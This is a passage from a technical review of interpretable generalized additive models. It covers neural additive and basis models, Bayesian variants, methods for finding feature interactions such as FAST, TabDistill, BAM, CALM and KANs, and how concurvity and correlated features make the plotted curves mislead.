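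Agarwal and colleagues tested this on six synthetic tasks that used the same functions of two features and differed only in their function of the third. With 2,500 training examples, the average mean squared error was 1.083 for separate NAMs and 0.712 for the multitask NAM. The data contained random noise, apparently with a standard deviation of 5/6. If so, no model could get below about 0.694, and the multitask NAM reduced the avoidable error from about 0.39 to about 0.02.

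On real data the gain was much smaller. Agarwal and colleagues used ProPublica's records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and treated reoffending by men and by women as two tasks. The overall AUC rose from 0.737 to 0.739, well within the variation between folds. The curves for the two sexes differed, however, and the seriousness of the charge mattered almost twice as much for women. Compared with men of the same group, predicted risk was lower for Black women and higher for white and Hispanic women. Separate curves for men and women let the effect of every feature depend on sex, which an ordinary NAM cannot represent. But only 19% of the defendants were women, and the tiny gain in AUC is weak evidence that the differences between the curves are real.

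The other example estimates how much each treatment helps a given Covid-19 patient. Nobody can observe this benefit directly, because the records contain only the treatments a patient received and whether the patient died. One NAM predicts the patient's risk without treatment, and another predicts the benefit of each drug, in log-odds, from the patient's age, lab results and other information. The model combines the untreated risk with the benefits of the drugs the patient received, and compares the result with the outcome. Gradient descent passes the error back through this calculation to adjust all the curves.

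In data from over 3,000 patients, the estimated benefit of anticoagulants and of anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen fell as a marker of inflammation rose, while the estimated benefit of steroids rose slightly. These estimates have the same weakness as the asthma term in the pneumonia model, because doctors chose who got which drug, and a "benefit" curve may partly reflect those choices. The paper also claims that NAMs are the only non-linear GAMs suitable for this design. That is too strong, because a spline is a weighted sum of fixed curves, and gradient descent can learn its weights too.

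### Neural basis models

A NAM grows quickly with the number of features, because each one needs its own network. The neural basis model of Radenovic and colleagues, who worked at Meta, has only one network for all the features. It takes a single number and returns $B$ outputs, the basis functions $h_1$ to $h_B$. Each feature's curve is a weighted sum of them:

$$f_i(x_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{B} a_{ik}\, h_k(x_i)$$

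Suppose there are two basis functions, a straight line $h_1(x) = x$ and a step $h_2$ that goes from 0 to 1 at $x = 0.7$. Age might have the weights 0.8 and 0.5, and blood pressure −0.2 and 0.9. For a patient whose age and blood pressure are both 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, age contributes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.14, and blood pressure contributes −0.2 × 0.8 + 0.9 = 0.74. In a real model, the network learns the basis functions, usually 100 of them, together with the weights. The features need a common scale because they all go through the same network.

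The shared network in a neural basis model has 62,820 parameters, and each feature adds about 100 more, compared with about 6,400 in a NAM. The two designs are equally large at ten features. For the 39 features of the FICO data, a NAM has 262,000 parameters and a neural basis model has 68,000. For a set of newsgroup posts with 146,016 word features, a NAM has 984 million and a neural basis model has 18 million. Most words are missing from any one post and have the value zero, so the shared network can compute its outputs for zero once and reuse them. This made the neural basis model 391 times faster than a NAM, which has to run a separate network for every missing word.

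The plots are as exact as those of a NAM, though every curve now has to be a mixture of the same functions. Neural basis models were still slightly more accurate than NAMs on every dataset where Radenovic and colleagues ran both. Their curves were also much more stable, with an average standard deviation of 0.20 over 100 training runs on the housing data, compared with 0.99 for NAMs. EBMs did better than neural basis models on two of the three datasets where EBMs were tested, with an RMSE of 0.559 against 0.564 on the housing data. The paper's claim that neural basis models were the best of all the GAMs therefore does not match its own results. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) has since extended both architectures.

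### Bayesian NAMs

Drawing many copies of a curve gives only a rough idea of its uncertainty. Bouchiat and colleagues found that copies with ReLU units tend to learn nearly the same function, so they can agree even where there is little data. Their alternative, the LA-NAM, calculates an uncertainty band for each curve from a single trained model.

The method starts by assuming that the weights of feature $d$'s network come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda_d$. Training finds the most probable weights given the data. The method then represents the other plausible weights by a normal distribution around this solution, which statisticians call a Laplace approximation. Its covariance is

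$$\Sigma_d = \Big[\sum_n \gamma_n\, J_d(x_n)^\top J_d(x_n) + \lambda_d I\Big]^{-1}$$

and the variance of the curve at a value $x$ is $J_d(x)\,\Sigma_d\,J_d(x)^\top$. The vector $J_d(x)$ lists how much the curve's height at $x$ changes with a small change in each weight. The factor $\gamma_n$ is $p(1-p)$ for a yes-or-no outcome, so patients with a predicted risk near 50% count the most.

With a single weight $\theta$ and the curve $f(x) = \theta x$, $J$ is $x$. If the sum over the data is 99 and $\lambda$ is 1, the variance of $\theta$ is 1/100 and its standard deviation is 0.1. The curve's standard deviation is then 0.05 at $x = 0.5$ and 0.2 at $x = 2$. In a real network, some weights mainly affect the curve in a region with few patients. The data only weakly constrain these weights, so the band is wide in that region.

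Bouchiat and colleagues also use the data to choose each $\lambda_d$. A large value pulls the network's weights towards zero and flattens its curve, which removes features that don't help. On synthetic data with one irrelevant feature, the LA-NAM correctly gave that feature a flat curve, while the standard NAM gave it a jagged one.

A flat curve can still mislead. The MIMIC-III data contained both bicarbonate, a blood measurement, and the anion gap, which is calculated partly from bicarbonate. The LA-NAM attributed the risk to the anion gap, and its curve for bicarbonate was flat. When Bouchiat and colleagues removed the anion gap and retrained the model, it showed low bicarbonate as a risk factor. The bands do not show this kind of uncertainty, because the method calculates each curve's band as if the other curves were fixed. Bouchiat and colleagues chose this so that the bands would reflect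 each curve's shape and not its arbitrary height.

On MIMIC-III, the LA-NAM reached an AUC of 0.796, compared with 0.776 for the standard NAM with ExU units and 0.790 for the best ReLU version. The Bayesian training helped, since an ordinary NAM with the same architecture as the LA-NAM reached only 0.775.

### Later comparisons with EBMs

On the same MIMIC-III task, an EBM scored 0.787, between the ExU and ReLU versions of the NAM. Bouchiat and colleagues also compared the models on predicting concrete strength, a task on which boosted trees had done well in 2012. The EBM had an RMSE of 5.15, a spline GAM 5.57 and the NAM 6.89, so with only 1,030 examples the NAM did worse than the splines it was meant to improve on.

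*Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2024) reports results on 14 datasets. The EBM did better on eight and the NAM on six, mostly by small margins. On the datasets scored by AUC, the EBM led by at most 0.013 and the NAM by at most 0.003. The comparison probably favours the NAM, because Zhang and colleagues tuned its settings but left the EBM's at their defaults. An EBM therefore seems the safer first choice for plain tabular prediction.

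Zhang and colleagues also question whether the feature networks need to be deep. Their version has a single layer of 100 cosine functions with fixed frequencies, so training only has to find one weight per cosine for each feature. This problem has a single best solution, so the curves do not depend on a random starting point. On one set of loan data, a pass through the training examples took 0.05 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 5.5 seconds for a NAM on a graphics processor. The simpler model had a higher AUC than the NAM on seven of the eight datasets scored by AUC. A spline is also a weighted sum of fixed curves, so this design is closer to the GAMs of 1986 than to a deep network.

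## Interactions: what sums of single-feature curves cannot represent

In a GAM, moving one feature from one value to another changes the score by the same amount for every case. If a balcony adds 60 to the rent of a flat with a lift, it also has to add 60 to the rent of a flat without one. For a function $f$ of two features, this means that the step from $a'$ to $a$ has the same effect at $b$ as at $b'$:

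$$f(a,b) - f(a,b') - f(a',b) + f(a',b') = 0$$

Every function of the form $g(a) + h(b)$ passes this test, because each term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The reverse also holds. If the equation is true for all values, one can fix $a'$ and $b'$ and rearrange it:

$$f(a,b) = f(a,b') + [f(a',b) - f(a',b')]$$

The first part depends only on $a$ and the bracket only on $b$, so $f$ is a sum of two curves. The functions that pass the test are therefore exactly those that a GAM with two features can represent. With more features, every pair has to pass the test at all values of the remaining features.

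### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is the simplest function that fails. It takes two yes-or-no features and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The test gives

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 0 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -2$$

Suppose that all four inputs are equally likely and an additive model tries to fit them with the smallest squared error. The same calculation on the model's own predictions gives zero, so its four errors have to make up the missing −2 between them. The sum of their squares is smallest when they share it equally, which makes each error 1/2 in size. The best additive model therefore predicts 1/2 for every input. Both of its curves are flat, and it does no better than a model that ignores the features, even though together they determine the outcome completely. (A decision tree can represent exclusive-or with two levels of tests.)

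### Additivity depends on the scale

The link function changes which functions count as additive. Lou and colleagues, in the 2013 paper that introduced the GA2M, use an example that contains $x_1^2 x_3$. If $x_1$ is 1 or 2 and $x_3$ is 1 or 3, this expression takes the values 1, 3, 4 and 12, and the test gives 12 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 6. But its logarithm is $2\log x_1 + \log x_3$, a sum of two single-feature curves, so the test gives 0.

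Whether two features interact can depend on the scale of the output. Suppose two risk factors each add 1 to the log-odds of a person who starts at 0. The risk is 50% with neither factor, 73.1% with one and 88.1% with both. In log-odds, the interaction test gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so the factors do not interact. In percentage points, it gives 88.1 − 73.1 − 73.1 + 50 = −8.1, so they do. A claim that two features interact is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

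No increasing link function can make exclusive-or additive, however. The scores for (1,0) and (0,1) would both have to be higher than those for (0,0) and (1,1), but in an additive model the two pairs of scores have the same total.

### Adding pairs of features

The GA2M gets around the limit by adding functions of two features:

$$g(E[y]) = b + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each $f_{ij}$ is a surface that can be drawn as a heat map with one feature on each axis. The number of possible surfaces grows quickly, because $n$ features form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. With 20 features there are 190 pairs. The 46 features of the pneumonia model form 1,035 pairs, of which the model used 10, and the 3,956 features of the readmission model form 7.8 million. Nobody can read that many plots, and even fitting them all would be slow.

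Lou and colleagues therefore developed FAST, a cheap procedure for ranking the pairs:

1. Fit a GAM without pairs, and compute the residual for each case, which is the part of the outcome that the GAM did not explain.
2. Take a pair of features and cut the range of each in two. This divides the cases into four groups.
3. Predict the average residual in each group, and measure the squared error that remains.
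4. Repeat this for every combination of cuts, and keep the lowest error as the pair's result.
5. Rank all pairs by their results, and fit proper surfaces for those at the top.

With exclusive-or, the first step leaves residuals of −1/2 for (0,0) and (1,1) and +1/2 for the other two inputs. One cut on each feature puts every input in its own group, so the remaining error is zero and the pair ranks at the top of the list. A cut on only one feature would not reduce the error, because the residuals on each side of it average to zero. An ordinary decision tree, which picks the best single cut first, would therefore choose its first cut essentially at random. When Lou and colleagues fit the final surfaces, they avoid this by trying every first cut together with the best second cuts on either side of it.

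FAST is quick because it reads the data only once per pair. In their experiments, Lou and colleagues divided each feature into eight ranges, which gives 7 × 7 = 49 ways to cut both features once. FAST totals the residuals in each cell of the eight-by-eight grid, then adds up cells to get the totals for the four groups that each combination of cuts creates. On 10,000 points from an artificial function of ten features, it ranked all the pairs in under a second. Grove, a rival method that was probably the most accurate available at the time, took almost a week.

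Ten of the function's 11 true interactions ranked highest, and the last ranked below a false one. The results were worse on harder problems. With 100 features, and so 4,950 pairs, FAST needed at least a million examples to reach an average precision above 0.7, where 1 means that every true pair ranks above every false one. FAST also picks false pairs when features are correlated. If $x_1$ interacts with $x_2$, and $x_6$ is nearly a copy of $x_1$, then $x_6$ seems to interact with $x_2$ too. In one such test, the surface for the false pair shrank quickly once the model fitted it alongside the surface for the true pair.

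Lou and colleagues then tested whether adding pairwise interactions to a GAM was enough to match an opaque model. With the GAM's error set to 1.00, the GA2M's error averaged 0.84 on five regression tasks and 0.81 on five classification tasks, compared with 0.83 and 0.79 for random forests. On distinguishing the letters A–M from N–Z, where additive models had fallen furthest behind, the error rate fell from 17.8% with the GAM to 8.6% with the GA2M, compared with 6.2% for the random forest.

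These models were much less readable than the pneumonia model, though. They used up to 1,000 pairs each, and the one for the letters used every pair, which takes more than a hundred heat maps to show. On a telecommunications task, adding 1,000 pairs chosen by FAST cut the RMSE from 21.6 to 10.6, but 1,000 random pairs cut it to 11.4. The random set contained most of the roughly 1,150 possible pairs. The experiments are good evidence that functions of two features are usually enough for accuracy, but weaker evidence on whether a few such functions would be enough.

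Surfaces also make the single-feature curves less well determined. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) point out in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that terms with more features can absorb the effects of terms with fewer. If a balcony adds 60 to every rent, a model could put the 60 in the surface for balconies and lifts and leave the balcony's own curve flat, without changing any prediction. Fitting the single-feature curves first and then holding them fixed, as Lou and colleagues do, largely prevents this.

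### Asking a foundation model which features interact

FAST considers only pairs of features, and it examines each pair separately. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes TabDistill, a method that gets the list of interactions from a stronger model. That model is TabPFN, an existing large neural network trained on synthetic tables, which takes a whole new dataset as input and predicts outcomes without further training. For each case, a second program hides different subsets of the features, records how TabPFN's prediction changes, and works out which combinations matter. TabDistill counts how often each combination appears and adds the most frequent ones to an EBM as extra terms. The EBM alone makes the final predictions, so its plots still show exactly what it computes.

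The combinations can contain more than two features, and the paper's data on used Fiat 500 cars show why that could be useful. The median prices, in dollars, were:

| Cars | In the west | In the east |
|---|---|---|
| Sport models, south | 5,900 | 5,800 |
| Other models, south | 9,400 | 9,300 |
| Sport models, north | 5,700 | 5,500 |
| Other models, north | 9,390 | 9,800 |

In the south, both types cost 100 dollars less in the east than in the west, so the additivity test gives zero. In the north, sport models cost 200 less in the east and the others cost 410 more, so the test gives 610. How longitude interacts with the type of car thus depends on latitude, and no sum of two-feature surfaces can represent that. (These are raw medians, so differences in the age or mileage of the cars might explain the pattern.)

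Jia and colleagues compared TabDistill with FAST on 79 small datasets by ranking nine selection methods, most of them variants of TabDistill. When the EBM could use only one interaction, TabDistill had an average rank of 1.82 for absolute error on the regression tasks, and FAST 3.56. With eight interactions, the ranks were 4.23 and 4.91. For AUC on the classification tasks, FAST was slightly ahead with five and six interactions. Ranks don't show how large the differences are, and on the Fiat data the average errors were very close, at 536 for TabDistill and 540 for FAST. The comparison also favours TabDistill because it counts a combination of three or four features as one interaction, the same as a pair, even though the larger combination doesn't fit on a single heat map. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that TabDistill can pass on false interactions from the foundation model and often needs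 a lot of computation on large datasets.

### Simpler surfaces

Even a single heat map can be hard to read if it is full of irregular patches. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that this is the normal result of letting EBMs and similar models fit surfaces freely, and that a practitioner cannot check such surfaces against what they know. His bivariate additive model (BAM) is a GA2M in which every term is a smooth hill or valley. The basic version of a term is

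$$f_k(z) = a_k \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z - b_k)^\top C_k^{-1}(z - b_k)\right)$$

where $z$ holds the values of the two features, $a_k$ is the height (negative for a valley), $b_k$ is the position of the centre, and $C_k$ sets the widths and the tilt. In the version that Koike tests, the slope can be steeper on one side than on the other. Eight numbers then describe a term completely: one for the height, two for the centre, one for the tilt and four for the widths. A single long, narrow hill that runs diagonally from (0,1) to (1,0) comes close to exclusive-or.

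The feature pairs are selected during training. Each of a term's two inputs starts as a weighted average of all the features. The training program gradually shifts all of each input's weight onto one feature, then refines the hill for the selected pair. The result depends on the random starting point, so Koike trains each model ten times and keeps the one that fits the training data best.

His example predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic with three terms. The first raises the log-odds of survival for women in first class, the second lowers them for older passengers in third class, and the third raises them for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, the terms contribute 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097, and the constant is −0.010. The total is −1.92, which corresponds to a 13% chance of survival. Nearly all of the total comes from the term for age and class.

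Koike compared a BAM with 15 terms to other models on six datasets, including these four:

| Model | California Housing (RMSE) | Bikeshare (RMSE) | Wine (RMSE) | Adult (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.728 | 141.9 | 0.755 | 0.907 |
| EBM without pairs | 0.550 | 99.8 | 0.698 | 0.928 |
| BAM | 0.589 | 66.0 | 0.721 | 0.912 |
| EBM with pairs | 0.462 | 49.4 | 0.667 | 0.929 |
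| Deep network | 0.512 | 56.1 | 0.670 | 0.897 |
| XGBoost | 0.469 | 40.6 | 0.633 | 0.928 |

Pairs help much more on some datasets than on others. On Bikeshare, which records hourly bicycle rentals, they halve the EBM's error and close 85% of its gap to XGBoost. On California Housing, where prices depend on latitude and longitude together, they reduce the error by 16% and bring the EBM level with XGBoost. On the Adult data, pairs make almost no difference, and XGBoost does no better than the EBM without them.

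Koike describes BAM's accuracy as comparable to that of standard GAMs, which is a little generous, because BAM did worse than the EBM without pairs on four of the six datasets. It was far better on Bikeshare, and its small lead on the Titanic data is well within the variation between test folds. On California Housing, smooth hills are probably too crude to capture how house prices vary by location. A BAM has only 15 plots, though, while an EBM with the default settings Koike used can have 65 surfaces and 13 curves on the 13 features of Bikeshare. He left most of the competing models at their defaults, so small differences in the table mean little.

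### Curves that depend on conditions

In the bicycle data, the effect of the hour on rentals depends on whether it is a working day. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) presents a type of model called CALM, which represents the effect of the hour as two single-feature curves, one for working days and one for days off. The working-day curve has peaks for the morning and evening commutes, while the other has one broad peak around midday. Between 8 and 10 in the morning, predicted rentals fall by 353 on working days and rise by 134 on days off, so the additivity test gives −487. A GAM has only one curve for the hour, so it has to average the two.

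In general, each feature in a CALM has several curves, and a small decision tree over the other features determines which one applies. By default, the tree is at most two splits deep, so a feature has at most four curves. To find the conditions, a program first trains an opaque model, XGBoost, and looks for features whose effect on its predictions varies a lot between cases. For each of these features, it searches for conditions within which the effect is nearly the same in every case. It keeps only the trees that clearly help to reproduce XGBoost's predictions, then fits all the curves to the original data. As with TabDistill, the opaque model is not used for the final predictions, but a CALM cannot find an interaction that the opaque model missed.

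The researchers tried the method on three artificial problems with three features each. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that each model explains:

| Structure of the data | EBM without pairs | EBM with pairs | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve of $x_3$ switches with the sign of $x_2$ | 0.731 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
| Curve of $x_3$ switches with the signs of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.476 | 0.711 | 0.990 |
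| Effects of $x_2$ and $x_3$ multiply smoothly | 0.531 | 0.972 | 0.958 |

No GA2M can represent the second problem, because it involves three features at once. In the third, the effect of $x_2$ changes continuously with $x_3$, so a CALM can only approximate it with a few separate curves, though the approximation was quite close.

Across 24 real datasets, CALM beat the EBM without pairs on 11 and tied on 13. Against an EBM with pairs, it won on one, tied on 12 and lost on 11. It added about eight curves to a GAM on average, while the EBM with pairs added about 15 surfaces. CALM is therefore somewhat less accurate than the EBM with pairs, but its plots should be easier to read.

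In the bicycle model, the temperature also has two curves, one for the hours up to 6 am and one for later hours. Moving the hour from 6 to 7 therefore changes the contributions of both the temperature and the year. Together, these changes add between 36 and 334 rentals, depending on the case, and the curve for the hour does not include them. CALM marks each such jump with a dotted line and an arrow showing its direction, so a feature that affects many others gets many dotted lines.

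In a user study, 25 people answered questions about how the prediction changes with the hour. They got 54% right with CALM's curves and 34% with a GA2M's curve and heat maps. The study did not balance the order in which people saw the two models, which may account for part of the difference. Even with CALM's simpler plots, people got nearly half of the answers wrong, although about half of the participants had described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning.

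### Composing one-variable functions

There is a way to represent every continuous function using only curves and addition, if one may apply curves to sums as well as to features. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, from the 1950s, says that any continuous function of $n$ features, each between 0 and 1, has the form

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{q=0}^{2n} \Phi_q\!\left(\sum_{p=1}^{n} \phi_{q,p}(x_p)\right)$$

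where all the $\Phi_q$ and $\phi_{q,p}$ are continuous functions of one variable. A GAM has a single inner sum, and the link function fixes the outer curve in advance. The theorem allows $2n+1$ inner sums, each with an outer curve of its own.

Exclusive-or needs only one inner sum. Let $s = a + b$ and $\Phi(s) = s(2-s)$. Then $\Phi$ is 0 at $s = 0$, 1 at $s = 1$ and 0 again at $s = 2$. This works because $\Phi$ rises and then falls, which a link function cannot do. But a reader can no longer interpret the inner curves as in a GAM. The inner curve for $a$ is a rising straight line, yet raising $a$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output whenever $b$ is 1. The effect of $a$ depends on where the sum lies on the outer curve, and therefore on $b$.

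Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, turned the theorem into a type of neural network. Where the units of an ordinary network use weights, a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, applies a separate learned curve to each input and then only adds the results:

$$x_j^{(\ell+1)} = \sum_i \phi_{\ell i j}\big(x_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Here $x_i^{(\ell)}$ is the $i$-th value in layer $\ell$, and each $\phi_{\ell i j}$ is usually a spline. With one layer and one output, the model is a GAM. With 20 features, a middle layer of five sums and one output, the model has 105 curves, fewer than the 190 surfaces of a full GA2M. One can plot all 105, but the horizontal axis of each of the last five is a sum of 20 curves. As with "component 7", a reader who doesn't know what that sum measures cannot interpret the curve.

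Liu and colleagues nevertheless claim that KANs are more interpretable than ordinary networks, as well as more accurate, on small scientific tasks. *Singularity Formation* (2026) adds that the connections between the curves are simple enough to explain. That is plausible when the data follow a short formula, since researchers can then replace each learned curve with a standard function such as a sine or a square. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions that people have rediscovered known physical equations this way. But *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) warns that the curves in an accurate KAN may not match any simple function. They did in *An Interpretable AI Framework to Disentangle Self-Interacting and Cold Dark Matter* (2025), a study of galaxy clusters in which standard functions fitted every active part of the KAN with an $R^2$ above 0.99. A match this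 close lets researchers write the network as a formula, but they still have to work out what its intermediate sums represent.

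## Where the plotted curves mislead

The plots of an additive model show exactly what the model computes, but they are much weaker evidence about what people usually want to learn from them, such as how blood pressure affects the risk of dying. The asthma term in the pneumonia model reflected a real pattern in the data, but the pattern came from how hospitals treated asthmatics. A more basic problem is that the data often don't determine the curves. Two models can make almost the same predictions with very different curves, and at most one set of curves can be right about the world.

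### Moving a constant and moving a whole function

Centring the curves, as backfitting does, prevents a constant $\Delta$ from moving between them:

$$f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) = [f_1(x_1) + \Delta] + [f_2(x_2) - \Delta]$$

Now suppose a dataset contains every patient's weight twice, in kilograms as $x_1$ and in pounds as $x_2$. After rescaling both to an average of zero and the same spread, $x_1 = x_2$ for every patient. In that case a whole function $h$ can move between the curves:

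$$f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) = [f_1(x_1) + h(x_1)] + [f_2(x_2) - h(x_2)]$$

Suppose a dataset records weight in both kilograms and pounds, and standardising makes the two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, equal to the same value $x$. If the true effect of weight is $2x$, an additive model can represent it with the curves $2x_1$ and 0, $x_1$ and $x_2$, or $-3x_1$ and $5x_2$. In the last model's plots, weight would appear protective in kilograms and dangerous in pounds. Centring the curves does not help, because they all already average zero.

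The three models agree only when the two weights match. If a clerk mistypes one, so that $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the models give 2, 1 and −3. The choice of curves can therefore affect predictions as well as explanations.

Concurvity is the general form of this problem. It occurs when other features can together imitate a function of feature $i$:

$$h_i(x_i) \approx \sum_{j \ne i} h_j(x_j)$$

One can then add any multiple of $h_i$ to feature $i$'s curve, subtract the same multiple of each $h_j$ from the other curves, and leave the predictions nearly unchanged. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, encountered this with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness by adding separate scores for eye, verbal and motor responses. Their model had curves for both the total and the separate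 scores, so a reader had to interpret them all together.

Concurvity can occur even when the features are uncorrelated. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) drew $x_1$ from a normal distribution around zero and set $x_2 = |x_1|$. These features have zero correlation because $x_2$ is large at both ends of the range of $x_1$. But the curve for $x_1$ can be the absolute value function, which makes its output identical to $x_2$. Their NAM, trained to predict $x_2$ from both features, learned two curves with a correlation of 0.92.

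Flexible curves make the problem worse because they can approximate more functions. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) considers additive models in which one term is a deep network that can reproduce the effects of the other features. The data then cannot determine how to divide the prediction between the network and the other terms. Even a one-layer network has this problem if its inputs outnumber the training cases.

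### A simulation with two good answers

Exact duplicates are easy to spot and delete. Zhang and colleagues give a less obvious example. They borrowed a simulation from Kovács (2022) with seven features. The first three are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the rest depend on them:

$$X_4 = X_2^3 + X_3^2 + \varepsilon_4, \qquad X_5 = X_3^2 + \varepsilon_5$$

$$X_6 = X_2^2 + X_4^2 + \varepsilon_6, \qquad X_7 = X_1 X_2 + \varepsilon_7$$

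$$Y = 2X_1^2 + X_5^3 + 2\sin(X_6) + \varepsilon_Y$$

The noise terms have a standard deviation of 0.05 for the features and 0.5 for the outcome $Y$. Only $X_1$, $X_5$ and $X_6$ appear in the formula for $Y$, but a model can replace the curve for $X_5$ with one for $X_3$ and fit almost as well, because $X_5$ is nearly $X_3^2$ and so $X_5^3$ is nearly $X_3^6$.

A NAM with all seven features had a test error (RMSE) of 0.521. The error was 0.528 with only $X_1$, $X_5$ and $X_6$, and 0.539 with only $X_1$, $X_3$ and $X_6$. The errors of the two three-feature models differ by about as much as each model's error varied between its five training runs. More data would not separate them by much, because even perfectly fitted curves would have errors of about 0.500 and 0.503.

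But the explanations have different practical consequences. Someone who relied on the model without $X_5$ would wrongly conclude that changing $X_5$ has no effect on $Y$. Changing $X_3$ does affect $Y$, but only through the features that depend on it. So to decide which feature to act on, we need to know how the features influence each other, which test error doesn't measure.

### Equally accurate models of the same defendants

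Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found similar disagreements in real data. They trained several kinds of additive model on ProPublica's records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. A spline model showed a strong effect of race on reoffending, while a variant of the EBM showed none. The spline also showed risk rising steeply with the length of a defendant's stay, but FLAM, which penalises every change in a curve's height, showed a flat line. The three models' AUCs were between 0.742 and 0.745, a smaller difference than the variation of about 0.015 between runs of each model.

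The EBM variant adds each new tree to whichever feature reduces the error most, instead of taking the features in turn. A strong feature can therefore absorb the effect of a weaker, correlated one. The curve for race can then be flat even if predictions differ by race through the other features. For detecting bias, Chang and colleagues therefore prefer models that spread effects over many features.

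They also argue that models that rely on few features can make worse predictions for small groups. Removing race from the EBM raised its error (the average negative log-probability of the actual outcomes) by 0.1% overall but by 6% for Asian defendants. This is weak evidence, because there were only 31 Asian defendants. On a larger income dataset, the variant's error was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall and 19% higher for the smallest racial group, which had 271 people.

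The fitting method also affects the shape of individual curves. In the MIMIC-II intensive care data, missing values of PFratio, the oxygen measure, create a sharp dip at 332. Splines are too smooth to represent it, and Chang and colleagues found that the spline curve underestimated the risk over the whole range from 300 to 600. EBMs showed the dip clearly, as well as drops in risk when systolic blood pressure reached 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute these drops to doctors treating patients more aggressively above these thresholds.

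Another of their experiments weakens this explanation. They generated new outcomes from the curves of an additive model fitted to real patients, then checked whether other methods could recover those curves. Each method tended to do best on outcomes from a model of its own kind. When the true blood pressure curve was a smooth spline, the tree-based methods still produced a drop at 175 and an abrupt jump at 225. Sudden changes at these values may come partly from the fitting method, even though the medical explanation sounds plausible.

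Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based models overall, based on ranks for six properties, including accuracy and the ability to show anomalies. The recommendation depends on the choice of properties. In the experiment with known curves, FLAM had the best average score for its worst cases, at 53.8 out of 100, just ahead of boosted single-split trees at 52.2. EBMs scored 38.1 and splines 35.1.

Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, fitted additive models to the California housing data in four ways, including backfitting, a NAM and boosted single-split trees. The curves nearly coincided where data were plentiful and differed mainly at extreme values. But average rooms and average bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8, so the data don't determine their separate curves well. Di Cecco thinks the methods agree on these two curves partly because they share a preference for smooth curves.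 If so, close agreement between methods doesn't show that the curves are right.

### Penalising correlated curves

Siems and colleagues try to choose among the possible curves during training. They add a penalty to the prediction error, equal to a constant $\lambda$ times the average absolute correlation between the curves of $p$ features:

$$R_\perp = \frac{2}{p(p-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\mathrm{Corr}\big(f_i(x_i), f_j(x_j)\big)\big|$$

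If curves are uncorrelated, the variance of their sum equals the sum of their variances, so they can cancel out completely only if every curve is flat. Requiring the curves to be uncorrelated excludes the model with $-3x_1$ and $5x_2$, whose curves have a correlation of −1.

When Siems and colleagues gave a NAM two identical features, the penalty made it use one at random and ignore the other. They also tried two features with a correlation of 0.9, only one of which affected the outcome. The penalised model used the correct feature more often than the other. This is an improvement on an ordinary NAM, which tends to divide the effect between the two.

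Siems and colleagues trained 60 NAMs with the penalty and 60 without it on the California housing data. Without the penalty, the curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other out. The penalty made both curves nearly flat but hardly changed the curve for median income, which has little correlation with the other features. It also raised the average RMSE from about 0.58 to 0.64. Siems and colleagues consider this increase modest, but it is more than a third of the NAM's advantage over linear regression on these data.

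The importance of correlated features such as latitude and longitude also fell into two clusters, because some penalised models relied on one feature and some on the other. House prices depend on both, so a tidier set of curves can leave out a real effect, and which one it leaves out may depend on the random starting point.

Zhang and colleagues also object that uncorrelated curves can still depend on each other. Suppose the effect of weight is $x + x^2$ and weights are spread symmetrically around zero. A model could give $x_1$ the curve $x_1$ and $x_2$ the curve $x_2^2$. These have zero correlation, so there is no penalty, but the plots would suggest that weight has a linear effect in kilograms and a curved one in pounds.

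Their own example is the function $\min(x_1, x_2) - 0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2$, with a correlation of 0.9 between the features. As they increased the penalty, the NAM's curves became less correlated but stayed dependent in a non-linear way. No NAM can represent the interaction in this function, so concurvity is not the only difficulty. Zhang and colleagues suggest penalties that also measure non-linear dependence. Such a penalty would rule out the split into $x_1$ and $x_2^2$, but if the features were identical, the choice between them would still be arbitrary.

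### Showing experts several models

Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers should give experts a range of good models instead of a single one. They cite *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which describes a way to compute such a range. The range includes all additive models whose loss (prediction error plus penalties for complexity) is within a small margin, such as 1%, of the lowest possible. Statisticians call this the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

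Zhong and colleagues cut each feature into ranges, so that a model is just a list $\omega$ of step heights. Near the best model $\omega^*$, the loss $L$ is approximately quadratic, and the models with a loss of at most $\theta$ approximately satisfy

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\omega - \omega^*)^\top H (\omega - \omega^*) \le \theta - L(\omega^*)$$

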